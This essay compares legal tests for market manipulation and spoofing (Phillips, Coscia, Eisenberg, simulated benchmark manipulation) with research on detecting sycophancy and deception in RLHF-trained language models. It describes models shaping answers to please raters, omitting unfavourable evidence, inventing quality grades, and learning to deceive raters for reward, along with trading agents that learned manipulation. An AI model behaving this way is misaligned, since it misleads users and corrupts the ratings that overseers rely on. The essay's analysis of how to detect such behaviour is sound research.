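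In *ATSI* (2007), the same court accepted that scienter is sometimes the only thing that separates legitimate trading from manipulation. Other appeals courts were divided. Fox and colleagues read a 2001 Third Circuit decision, *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, as requiring something beyond the trades, because the essence of manipulation was putting inaccurate information into the market. That same year, the D.C. Circuit held that an improper purpose could make otherwise lawful trades illegal. In 2016, the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter.

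In 1991, Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. In their view, large markets absorb most trades without much change in price. If buying does push a price up, selling will push it back down, so the would-be manipulator buys high, sells low and eventually gives up. They also argued that no observable conduct distinguishes a manipulative trade from an honest one, so a ban would make courts guess at motives, and traders would avoid useful trades for fear of a wrong guess.

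Steve Thel replied in 1994 that *Mulheren* shows how manipulation can be profitable. The trades may lose money, but the trader can make far more through a separate deal tied to the price, such as Phillips's option. Fox and colleagues agree, but point out that the example does not rebut Fischel and Ross's argument where there is no outside deal. Fox and colleagues argue that manipulation can be profitable even then, if the first trades move the price more than the reverse trades do.

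They illustrate this with a bond that its holder can exchange for $250,000 worth of a company's shares at the current share price. The shares trade at $10. The holder borrows 50,000 shares and sells them for an average of $7.50 each, or $375,000, which drives the price down to $5. The bond then converts into exactly 50,000 shares, which the holder uses to repay the loan. The holder has turned $250,000 into $375,000 without having to buy shares in the market, which would have pushed the price back up.

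Fox and colleagues take the objection about motives more seriously. When a manipulator's trades look the same as an honest investor's, they would impose penalties only with direct evidence of purpose, such as an email. But they think observable conduct is sometimes enough. If someone with an outside interest in a price buys just before that price determines the payout, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had some other reason. Phillips's order to stop at 12.499 is similar evidence.

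In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher (2019) believes that real trades can distort markets, but argues that regulators have treated a bad motive as if it were itself the harm. Fletcher argues that courts should consider the trader's intent together with the effect on the market. Trades may harm the market's efficiency by interfering with accurate pricing, and Fletcher lists three warning signs: one trader dominates the market, prices swing sharply, or there are few people to trade with. Trades may also harm the market's integrity by creating conditions that improperly reduce a counterparty's chance of success.

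Phillips's trades look bad on this test because he overwhelmed a quiet market and thereby took $20 million from a counterparty. The warning signs are less decisive in DRW's case, where a judge found nothing wrong with the firm's bids even though it also dominated a market with very little trading. Fletcher treats the signs as reasons to investigate, which seems right. The word "improperly" still leaves a court to decide which ways of beating a counterparty are fair, which is much the same problem as before.

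### Asking a model the same question twice

The jury had to infer from calls, messages and trading records what Phillips would have done on the night of 26 December without the option. With a language model, a researcher can run the but-for test as an experiment. The researcher can ask the same question again, changing only whether the rater's approval matters or giving the rater the opposite view, and check whether the model gives the same answer in the same words.

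Suppose a company shows 40 customers two package designs, and 24 prefer the new one. A user asks a model whether this shows that customers in general prefer the new design. The evidence is weak, because if customers were evenly divided, one design or the other would get at least 24 of the 40 votes about 27% of the time.

The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in the user's opinion. In one, the user is convinced that customers prefer the new design. In the other, the user is equally convinced that they don't. A third prompt gives no opinion and serves as a baseline. Because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, the researcher runs each prompt 100 times. These results are invented:

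| User's stated opinion | Model says evidence is weak | Model says customers prefer new design | Model says they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Customers prefer it | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Customers do not prefer it | 70 | 6 | 24 |

When the user states no opinion, the model wrongly endorses the new design 15 times, and this test gives no evidence that these are more than ordinary mistakes. When the user favours the new design, the number rises to 52. At least 37 of those 52 endorsements therefore depend on the user's opinion, although the researcher cannot tell which ones. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is about 6 percentage points. This comparison can begin to separate honest mistakes from answers shaped to please the rater, which the rating gap discussed earlier could not do.

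It still doesn't show that the model was responding to the prospect of approval. To test this, the researcher could keep the user's opinion in the prompt and add that nobody will rate the answer. If endorsements fell from 52 to about 15, approval would seem to matter. If they stayed at 52, the model might agree with people whether or not it could gain approval, or the added sentence might have had no effect.

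The jury in *Phillips* was instructed to consider how Phillips made the trades as well as whether he would have made them anyway. For a model, the equivalent of how a trade is made is how an answer is worded. The model might tell one user that the survey is "an encouraging start" and the other that it "does not establish a preference". Each phrase is defensible on its own, but together they show that the model adjusts its emphasis to suit the user. A researcher should compare how confident the answers sound and which facts they leave out, and check whether these differ more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

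Some differences are harmless. A good answer will correct a misunderstanding in the user's question, and a nervous beginner may need a gentler explanation than a statistician. A user's opinion can also be evidence, as when an experienced electrician describes what is probably wrong with a circuit. In the packaging example, the user's conviction adds no evidence to the survey, so it should not change the conclusion. As with iceberg orders, the researcher has to decide which reasons for a difference are legitimate before the but-for question is useful.

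### Habits and purposes

The paired prompts would miss a model that misleads everyone in the same way. Suppose training on raters' approval has taught a model to sound certain and to add an invented market survey to its answers. It does this whatever the user believes and whether or not anyone will rate the answer, so all the prompts produce the same behaviour and the model passes. A trader could pass for a similar reason by buying heavily at the end of every day for years, including days when no contract depended on the price.

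In that example, approval had its effect during training, before the conversation began. The researcher would therefore have to change the training instead, for example by training a second copy of the same starting model on gold labels. If only the copy trained on approval invents surveys, that is good evidence that approval produced the habit. This test is much more expensive than changing a sentence in a prompt, and the two training runs may differ in other ways that affect the result. It is also impossible where there are no gold labels.

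Even a clear difference between paired prompts doesn't establish scienter. The 37 extra endorsements show that the user's opinion changed the answers, but a model might do this without any plan to win approval. It might have learned the habit from human writing, in which people often agree with each other. Phillips's jury had to find an intent to defraud and a purpose to disregard the law. Without a formal definition of machine intent, it is hard to say what would count as either in a model. The written reasoning that some models produce before answering may be the closest thing to Phillips's messages, but a model could give the same slanted answer without writing down any aim.

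One response is to give more weight to harm, as Fletcher does for markets, and ask what happens to a user who pays for new packaging because of a bad answer. Another is to consider the developer, who does have purposes and can be reckless. Rule 180.1 does not cover ratings, but its recklessness standard is a useful comparison. A company that saw results like those in the table and released the model without trying to fix the problem would be harder to excuse than one that had no reason to suspect it.

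## Orders placed to be cancelled: deception without a false statement

Phillips misled the market with real trades, whereas a spoofer places bids or offers intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Congress prohibited spoofing by name in 2010. A spoofer doesn't have to say anything, so US courts have had to work out what an order communicates and when that message is false. A similar problem arises when an AI answer misleads a rater even though every sentence in it is true.

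### How a fake order makes money

An exchange displays an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell. Suppose the highest bid for coffee is $1.98 a pound and the lowest offer is $2.02, with 40 contracts waiting on each side. A trader bids for five contracts at $1.99. Nobody sells to her, because the market looks balanced at around $2.00.

She then offers 200 contracts for sale at $2.01, which cuts the share of buy orders in the book from 53% to 16%. Other traders infer that a large trader wants to sell and that the price is about to fall, so one of them sells her five contracts at $1.99. She immediately cancels the 200. She then uses a large fake bid in the same way to sell her five contracts at $2.01. If each contract covers 1,000 pounds, she has made $100 without any change in the supply of coffee or the demand for it.

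Michael Coscia did this with software for ten weeks in 2011. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round in copper futures that lasted about two-thirds of a second. Coscia sold five contracts after large buy orders had pushed the price up. He then offered 184 contracts to push the price down and bought five back one tick lower, the smallest possible price change. His programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and earned $1.4 million.

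### Orders that anyone could have accepted

Coscia argued that his large orders were real. They stayed open long enough for other traders to accept them, which led to thousands of completed trades, and they sometimes put up to $50 million at risk. The argument had some support from an earlier case about propane, in which a Texas court held that bids were not misleading because the defendants were willing and able to follow through on all of them. DRW's willingness to buy at the prices it bid had also counted heavily in its favour.

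The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, rejected the defence and upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud. The large orders could have been filled, but he had designed his programs to avoid that. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as one began to trade, or once the small order on the other side was complete. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Other traders took the large orders as evidence that somebody wanted to buy or sell on that scale, when nobody did.

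Frequent cancellation alone would not have proved this. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, often for ordinary reasons. The difference between his small and large orders was stronger evidence. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. An official from another exchange testified that Coscia was the only trader examined in that period whose large and small orders had completely different cancellation rates. Ripple also distinguished spoofing from iceberg orders, because a trader who places an iceberg order wants it to trade.

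In August 2025 the same court upheld the convictions of three precious metals traders who had entered their orders by hand. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan*, reports a similar contrast. In 100 episodes that prosecutors presented, 79.11% of the contracts in Smith's genuine orders traded, compared with 0.18% in his alleged spoof orders. An expert also found this pattern in Smith's and Nowak's broader trading, which matters because the prosecutors' selection could have exaggerated it. A colleague testified that Smith once threw his glasses at his screen when somebody accepted one of the suspect orders, which suggests he did not want it to trade.

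Smith and Nowak argued that they had at most intended to cancel if their genuine order on the other side traded first. Kirsch replied that the trader's intention when placing the order is what matters. Someone who is willing to trade under some condition does not intend to cancel, but waiting for the genuine order to trade before cancelling is how spoofing works.

All three defendants also argued that their counterparties got what they paid for. They said a buyer of gold futures received the agreed contract at the agreed price, and that the only misrepresentation concerned supply and demand, much like a bluff about one's negotiating position. The court answered that, under a Supreme Court ruling from earlier in 2025, tricking someone into a contract with a material misstatement can be fraud even without economic loss. It added that a spoofer, unlike a negotiator, deceives the whole market.

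### Where the false information lies

None of this requires a false sentence. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, another spoofing case, Tharp rejected the argument that wire fraud needs an express misrepresentation. Kirsch finds the implied misrepresentation in the gap between "the public perception of the intent to trade and the private intent to cancel". That perception comes from the basic assumption on the exchange that every order represents a genuine wish to trade.

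The Third Circuit set out a more general test in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). A fund lent Douglas Colkitt money on notes it could exchange for shares at a discount to the market price, then sold the same companies' shares short. Colkitt accused it of driving the price down. The court ruled for the fund, holding that trading is manipulative only if it puts inaccurate information into the market or creates a false impression of supply and demand. The fund's sales were real, and other traders could learn from them only that somebody was selling.

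Spoofing easily fits this formula because the order gives a false impression of what the trader is willing to do. The formula fits Phillips's conduct less easily, because he did buy the rand and misled others only about why.

### A lending platform with no rule to break

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg borrowed more than $100 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, an automated platform that let users borrow against the market value of their positions. He opened two accounts with opposite bets on the price of a token called MNGO. Then he drove up the price by buying large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, and borrowed against the bet that had gained value. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other bet. The loans took nearly everything the platform held. Eisenberg publicly called this a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said it was legal.

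A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned the whole verdict on two separate grounds, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*.

The two commodities convictions failed on venue, the requirement that prosecutors bring a case in a place connected to the crime. Eisenberg had not been in New York, and it was not enough that one Mango user and one platform's technology supplier were there. The judge still found that he had manipulated the price of MNGO, and prosecutors could potentially charge him elsewhere.

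Only the wire fraud acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone. Prosecutors argued that by borrowing, he had implicitly represented that his collateral was valuable and that nobody had manipulated its price. The judge found too little evidence of any falsehood. Mango had no rules about borrowing, did not prohibit manipulation and did not formally require repayment, so borrowing did not imply what prosecutors claimed.

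The absence of written rules is the main difference from the spoofing cases, where the exchange's rules and customs gave an order its meaning. It is not obvious that this difference should matter so much. A pawnbroker who posts no rules still assumes that a ring that looks gold is gold. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, arguing that it would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

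### False signals in an AI answer

Under a test like the one in *Colkitt*, an AI output would be deceptive if it gave the rater inaccurate information, either by stating it or by implying it through some sign that raters rely on. Suppose a user asks whether a herbal supplement helps people sleep. Ten trials of similar quality exist, and two found a benefit. If the model answers that most trials found a benefit, anyone with the ten trials can show that the answer is false.

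The model might instead describe the two favourable trials accurately and leave out the other eight. Every sentence would be true, but a rater would probably conclude that the evidence was good. Spoofers often do something similar, using an iceberg order to hide most of their genuine order while displaying the fake one in full. Rule 180.1 covers leaving out a material fact when that makes the speaker's other statements misleading. A researcher applying that standard here has to decide what a fair answer would have included, which is easy for ten trials and much harder for a question about the causes of a war.

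Or the model might say that the supplement "clearly" works, which also implies how far the reader can rely on the answer. A single wrong answer does not show that the confidence was unjustified, because even a reliable source is sometimes wrong. A researcher could instead check 200 answers in which the model said "clearly" or "certainly". If 120 are correct, the wording has misled raters who expected about 190 to be correct, but not raters who expected 120.

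Finally, the model might grade each trial from A to D under the heading "Quality assessment" without having opened any of them. The grades suggest careful reading, much as a large order suggests a wish to trade. If the model uses software tools to look things up, its developer can check the logs for evidence like Coscia's trading record. Suppose the model opened the trials in 4 of 500 answers that contained grades, but in 300 of 500 comparable answers without them. Nearly all the grades would then be unfounded, and the comparison would rule out the explanation that the model seldom opens sources for questions of this kind.

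Much formatting carries no such message. Numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow, and a rater who prefers them for that reason has not been deceived.

### What the model has to believe

The logs could show that a signal was false without showing that the model deceived anyone. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition under which an AI system deceives a person if it intentionally causes them to believe a false proposition that the system does not itself believe.

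Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so the definitions do not depend on whether a system is conscious. A system believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. It intends an effect if that effect is part of its reason for acting, meaning that it would have been willing to act differently if the effect had been guaranteed anyway. The coffee trader meets every condition because she makes others believe that somebody wants to sell 200 contracts, she knows that nobody does, and she would not have placed the order if they had already believed it.

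A researcher could test what a model believes about the supplement by asking it to choose which treatments a sleep clinic should fund. One version of the prompt would include reliable evidence that the supplement works, another would include reliable evidence that it doesn't, and a third would include neither. If the model chooses the supplement as rarely in the third version as in the second, it is not acting as though the supplement works. If it still tells raters that the supplement works, it meets the belief condition for deception.

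Comparing what a model tells a rater with how it acts can separate deception from honest error. A model that recommends an outdated drug dose, and also uses that dose when it plans a patient's treatment, appears to believe what it told the rater. But a language model may act on one belief in one prompt and on the opposite belief in another, which makes it unclear which belief should count.

The definition requires only that the system lack the belief, not that it think the proposition false. If the model would write the same invented grades whether the trials were good or bad, it has no belief about the trials' quality, but it could still deceive a rater about that quality. Whether it does depends on whether it writes the grades in order to convince the rater. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the rater is already convinced and seeing whether the grades disappear. If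 they remain, the model may be following a fixed habit from training, the same difficulty that arose with the but-for test.

The definition also suggests a reason to agree with the judge in Eisenberg's case. Mango's software responded to the price of MNGO but could not detect whether somebody had manipulated it, so it is hard to say that the software believed the price was genuine. Similarly, a reward model that receives only the text of an answer cannot detect whether anyone opened the trials. Yet this reasoning might also excuse spoofing aimed at trading algorithms, which were among Coscia's targets. The best reply is probably that those algorithms acted for people who did care whether the orders were genuine, and some of those people left the market. A developer who uses a reward model in place of raters could make the same argument.

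Ward and colleagues' definition of deception also requires that the person end up with a false belief. The spoofing statute is stricter, since a trader who places an order intending to cancel it breaks the law even if nobody reacts. The statute's approach seems more useful for testing a model before release, because a developer wants to find misleading answers before anyone believes them.

### Flattery, pressure and signals without a fixed meaning

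A model can influence someone without telling them anything false. It might tell the writer of a dull short story, "I can see how much of yourself you put into this." That may well be true, and it may win a thumbs up that honest criticism would not. Or it might ask a user who wants to cancel a subscription "Are you sure?" five times, until the user gives up. A question contains no claim, so a test for deception would miss it. Such a test would also miss some of the flattery that drew complaints after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

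Even when an answer sends a signal, people may disagree about what it means. If one rater takes "likely" to mean a 60% chance and another takes it to mean 90%, the same sentence can inform the first and mislead the second. Experienced users may ignore praise at the start of an answer because they see it every time, while newcomers take it as a judgment. Exchanges avoid much of this problem by requiring every order to be genuine, so all traders have the same reason to take an order seriously.

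A developer could adopt similar rules for some signals. It could announce that a citation means the model opened the source and found the claim there, and that "certainly" marks a kind of answer that has been correct at least 95% of the time on checkable questions. Raters would then know what to expect, and the developer could use logs and gold labels to count the breaches. A rule for how warmly a model may praise a short story would be much harder to write.

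## A trading program that learned to move a benchmark without being told to

In a simulated market built by University of Michigan researchers, a trading program learned to distort a price although nobody had programmed it to. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman discuss the result in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, a 2021 draft. Unlike Phillips or Coscia, the program had no messages or colleagues that could reveal a purpose.

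The price in question was a benchmark, a published figure computed from market data that sets payments under other contracts. The best-known example is LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other. More than $300 trillion of loans were tied to it. Banks supplied the data for LIBOR and could profit by skewing it. After the LIBOR scandal broke, regulators and academics pressed for benchmarks based on real trades, which are harder to distort. The simulation tested whether a trader could still distort such a benchmark by trading.

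### The simulated market

Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, model a market for one security, with an order book like those on real exchanges. Ten background traders and one manipulator each enter the market about 50 times. The security's true value fluctuates around 100,000, and each trader sees only an imprecise estimate of it. Traders also have private reasons to want more or less of the security, as real investors do.

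On each visit, a background trader cancels any old order and tries, with equal probability, to buy or sell one unit. It bids below its estimate of the unit's value, or asks above it, by a random margin of up to 1,000. If an order already in the book offers enough of that margin, the trader accepts that order instead.

The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades when the market closes. Every trade is for one unit, so they all count equally. Shearer and colleagues chose this benchmark because earlier theoretical work had found it fairly robust.

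The background traders have no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator has outside holdings of 40 units that gain when the benchmark rises, or 40 that gain when it falls. Its total profit is:

total profit = trading profit + (outside holdings × benchmark)

Shearer and colleagues first wrote the manipulation strategy by hand. The manipulator set its prices as a background trader would, then shifted them all by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its holdings. Holdings that gained from a fall in the benchmark counted as −40. The manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The researchers looked for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader could gain by switching to another available strategy, and ran each combination at least 50,000 times. In every market setting, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500, or 2.5% of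 the security's average value.

### Losing on the trades and profiting overall

The manipulator did worse in the market when it manipulated, because it traded at prices that did not match its own estimate of value. But its outside holdings gained more than it lost in the market.

As a simplified example of when this works, suppose the security is worth 100,000 and would normally always trade at that price. A manipulator with 40 units of outside holdings makes four of the purchases at 101,000 instead, and the other prices do not change.

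| | 20 trades in the benchmark | 100 trades in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the four purchases | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Rise in the benchmark | 200 | 40 |
| Gain on the outside holdings | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Overall result | 4,000 profit | 2,400 loss |

In this example, overpaying is profitable only if the manipulator holds more outside units than there are trades in the average. Real contracts tied to a benchmark are often far larger in total than the trading that sets it, but Zhang (2018) shows that this need not create a large incentive to manipulate if the underlying market is competitive enough. When many firms are ready to sell, a buyer has to trade a lot to move the price.

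The four sellers in the example gain 4,000 between them, and whoever took the other side of the outside contract loses 8,000. Shearer and colleagues found the same division in their simulation. The background traders profited from the manipulator's poor prices, so they had no reason to avoid the manipulator. But the total gains from trading fell, because those prices drew traders into positions they would not otherwise have wanted. People outside the market bore much of the cost.

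Shearer and colleagues chart these gains and losses without stating their sizes, so the clearest measure of the distortion is the shift of 2,500 in the manipulator's own orders. The benchmark would have moved less, because it also averages in trades between other people.

### Replacing the written rule with training

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. The reward combined trading profit with the value of the outside holdings, and no one told the program to shift its prices.

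Like the hand-written manipulator, the trained agent lost money on its trades but moved the benchmark and profited overall. Barr and colleagues report that it outperformed the hand-written strategy. That strategy was fairly easy to beat, since it shifted every price by the same amount whatever was happening in the market, and Shearer and colleagues had said that it might not be the most effective. It is still striking that training found a better strategy without starting from a description of manipulation. However, the researchers had given the agent an incentive to move the benchmark by including the outside holdings in the reward.

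A simulation like this can show that a program is able to learn manipulation, but not how often real programs do. This market had eleven traders, no news and no regulator watching for suspicious orders. The people who lost from the manipulation could not trade, whereas a real firm on the other side of a large contract might push the price back. Many real benchmarks also use more complex formulas. Byrd's *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* offers a more realistic setting in which simulated traders interact with recorded real orders, but those orders can't change in response to a manipulator.

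### The path from an order to the reward

A causal diagram shows the agent's motive clearly. Carroll and colleagues restate a definition from Tom Everitt and co-authors, under which a system has an instrumental control incentive over something if a causal path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the system's reward. The incentive is "instrumental" because influencing the thing is a means of getting the reward.

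In the simulation, the agent bids above the security's value and a seller accepts. The high price enters the average and raises the benchmark, which raises the value of the outside holdings and therefore the reward. Overpaying also lowers the agent's trading profit, which reduces the reward. Training favours the high bid when the gain through the benchmark exceeds the trading loss.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people may gain nothing by trying to change them. Similarly, in the example with 100 trades, the program can move the benchmark but loses money by doing so. Carroll and colleagues add that a system has more opportunities to manipulate if it optimises its reward over many future steps instead of just the next one.

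The simplest remedy is to remove the outside holdings from the reward. The agent could still move the benchmark, but it would earn nothing from it, and overpaying would reduce its reward, so training would discourage the high bids. A developer can make this change without knowing what the agent represents internally or how to define manipulation.

The remedy creates a problem for firms with good reasons to consider their outside holdings. An airline that owns contracts tied to the price of fuel needs to know about them when deciding how much more protection to buy. Carroll and colleagues describe another approach, in which designers train a system as if its actions could not affect the thing they want to protect. A developer could apply this to the trading agent by valuing its outside holdings at a benchmark that leaves out the agent's own trades. In the example, this would remove the four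 overpriced purchases from the benchmark, so the outside gain would disappear. But if other traders saw the high bids and raised their own, the benchmark would still rise.

A firm could also bring its holdings back into the process without noticing. Suppose it trains 20 agents on trading profit alone, tries each for a month, and keeps the one whose month had the highest firm-wide profit. The firm is then more likely to keep an agent that happens to push the benchmark in the firm's favour.

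### Manipulation that needs no outside holdings

Some manipulation makes money from the trades themselves, so rewarding a program only for trading profit would still leave it an incentive to manipulate. This is possible when a trader's purchases raise the price by more than later sales lower it. Fox and colleagues had made this point about human traders, and two studies from July 2026 gave learning agents a chance to exploit the difference.

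Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which a large order moves the price only slightly more than a small one. The lasting effect of an order is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.1. Ten separate purchases of one unit therefore raise the price about eight times as much as a single sale of ten units lowers it. A trader can buy gradually, then sell everything at once near the peak price. Large orders carry an extra cost, so this strategy works only if the trades are small enough.

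The agent had to finish with no holdings, so it could not profit just because the security rose in value. Its inputs were its current holdings, the time and the price, but not the formula for how trades moved the price. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell in the last one. The researchers compared it with a conventional program that had the right formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from data. The agent did better at medium volatility, and the conventional program did better when prices were calm.

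At the highest volatility, none of the methods made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of the market. Tsaknaki and colleagues had based that level on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, so it was the most realistic of the three. The reward may also have helped the agent, because its formula favoured buying at each step. When the researchers reversed a sign in the formula, the agent learned to sell first. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn such a strategy from limited data, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an ordinary stock market.

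In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large institution among 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after prices rise. They rewarded the institution only for its portfolio's return after 2,000 trading days. It learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days, in which it bought shares, pushed the price up and gradually sold. All 20 runs were profitable, with an average return of 37.7%.

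The institution pushed up the price partly by wash trading, placing buy and sell orders at the same time to create activity. Zhou and colleagues had included this among the agent's possible actions, so the agent did not invent it. But when they removed the effect of wash trades on the price, without retraining the agent, the cycles continued and the return was about the same. The way prices responded to large orders mattered more. In a mathematical version of the market, the cycles disappeared when an order's effect on the price was proportional to its size.

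Trading algorithms may also learn other forms of misconduct. In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will start spoofing, and found that market conditions on Nasdaq were conducive to it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) identified two mechanisms by which trading algorithms that use reinforcement learning can come to collude. Narrowing the reward to trading profit would not help prevent spoofing or collusion in these cases, because both increase that profit.

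### Did the agent intend to move the benchmark?

The older US test for manipulation requires specific intent to create an artificial price. A firm that deployed the Michigan agent could truthfully say it had only asked for profit. Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, called this kind of gap an "AI loophole", because most laws assume that people make decisions. One way to close the loophole would be to find the intent in the program itself.

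Carroll and colleagues summarise a definition of intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with higher expected utility according to its own world model and utility function. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each.

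A trading log could show that the agent placed a high bid and could have placed a lower one. The last condition is harder to establish because it concerns the agent's own predictions. Researchers can calculate that a high bid was the best choice in their simulation, but the agent may have chosen it for another reason. During training, developers often add random variation to an agent's actions so that it tries new things. A high bid produced this way would not be intended, even if it was the most profitable bid available. If a bid did meet all the conditions, this would show that the agent intended to bid high, but not that it did so to raise the benchmark.

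Under Henry Ashton's most basic definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The Michigan agent had alternatives, and its holdings show that it benefited. Whether it could observe the result depends on its design. If it received the reward only as a total, it might never have seen the benchmark as a separate number.

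The main difficulty is establishing foresight. Training could have made high bids more likely because high rewards tended to follow them, even if nothing in the network represented the benchmark. Both definitions therefore require access to the agent's world model, its internal picture of how actions lead to outcomes. Many learning agents have no explicit world model, and any implicit one is spread through the network's numbers, though it may be possible to find. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game came to represent the state of the board. A researcher could similarly look inside a trading network for a quantity that tracks the average price so far.

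A test based on behaviour avoids some of these problems. Zachary Kenton and co-authors define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A researcher could fix the benchmark at 100,000, retrain the program, and see whether it still overpaid. If it stopped, the overpaying probably depended on being able to move the benchmark. This wouldn't show that the program foresaw its effect on the benchmark, since a program that only repeats actions that earned rewards would also stop.

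### Proving what caused the price

A prosecutor would also have to show that the program caused the price to be wrong. Researchers can test this in a simulation by running the same market with and without manipulation, but a court can only look at the market as it happened, when the security's value was changing anyway and other traders were responding to many things at once. If the benchmark rose by 200 points, some of the rise may have come from the program and some from a real change in demand.

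It is also hard to trace responsibility to a person. One employee may have designed the reward, another supplied the trading data, and a third approved the program for use. The strategy came from thousands of small adjustments that none of them chose individually. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* (2025) summarises an argument by the law professor Tom Lin that existing law is hard to apply to such systems because it depends on finding people with bad intentions.

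Recklessness may fit this case better than specific intent. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A firm that trained a program to maximise profit, saw it repeatedly overpay just before a benchmark was set, and left it running would fit that description. Rule 180.1 covers reckless conduct, but it also requires a manipulative device or some form of deception. A firm that never examined its program's trades might also claim it had no warning.

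### Judging the conduct instead

Barr and colleagues propose defining manipulation by conduct, imposing duties that firms must meet before any harm occurs, and making sanctions lighter. Under that definition, a regulator could act against a program that traded at a loss in the market that sets a benchmark while the firm's outside contracts gained more than the program lost, without having to establish what the program foresaw. EU and UK rules already allow some cases to proceed without proof of intent. Fletcher's proposal, discussed earlier, would keep intent but add harm to the market.

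The law could require firms, for example, to test a program in a simulated market before using it and to keep records of their outside holdings. This would make it harder for a firm to benefit from not knowing what its program had learned. For a rule that a firm could break by accident, a fine and an order to repay the profit seem fairer than a criminal conviction like Phillips's.

Lin prefers to work through enforcement. He proposes that authorities seek heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct and show leniency to firms that had tried to prevent it, using a score that rises with aggravating factors and falls with good compliance. Critics of this approach say it leaves firms uncertain about the rules and can punish the same violation unequally. Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance.

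Some legal scholars already thought that US law required the wrong proof of manipulation. Verstein (2015) argues that requiring fraud is misguided, because a trader can bias a benchmark using only real trades, by buying aggressively in the market that determines it and selling elsewhere. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, in *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, welcome the lower standards of proof in the newer US rules, but warn that such broad rules invite abuse. They want regulators to rely more on economic analysis, including statistical screens that flag suspicious trading.

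The main objection to dropping the intent requirement is that innocent trading can look like manipulation. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* gives the examples of a pension fund that concentrates its trades at the close and an airline that hedges its fuel costs. Suppose the airline owns contracts that gain when a fuel benchmark rises. A supplier fails to deliver, so the airline urgently buys fuel at a high price during the hour that sets the benchmark. It has overpaid, moved the benchmark and gained on its contracts, even though it only wanted fuel for its aircraft.

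A sensible rule would exempt the airline because it had a business need. But a manipulator would claim the same exemption, and a court would have to decide whether the need was real, which is close to asking about purpose again. Records made in advance could help. The airline's explanation would be convincing if it had bought only the fuel it was short of, but the shortage wouldn't explain buying five times that amount. A conduct-based rule probably can't eliminate questions of purpose, but it can put the burden on the firm, which has the records and chose to deploy the program.

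### Approval in place of the benchmark

A trading program can also influence a price through language. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated trader that used a language model to post messages other traders could read. Through reinforcement learning, the trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

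For a language model trained by RLHF, a rater's approval plays the same role as the benchmark did for the Michigan agent. The model's answer affects its reward by affecting what the rater believes, so the model has an instrumental control incentive over those beliefs. Giving a better answer may still be the easiest way to win approval, but the model can learn to deceive raters even if the developer never asks it to.

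The Michigan agent lost money on the trades it used to manipulate the benchmark, which limited how much manipulation was profitable. In the basic form of RLHF, an error that the rater doesn't notice doesn't reduce the model's reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit manipulation, but it applies to accurate answers too.

Narrowing the reward is also harder for language models. A developer could remove the outside holdings from the trading agent's reward and still train it on trading profit. Removing approval from basic RLHF would leave no reward, and many requests have no gold label to replace it.

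## Models that learned to convince raters of wrong answers

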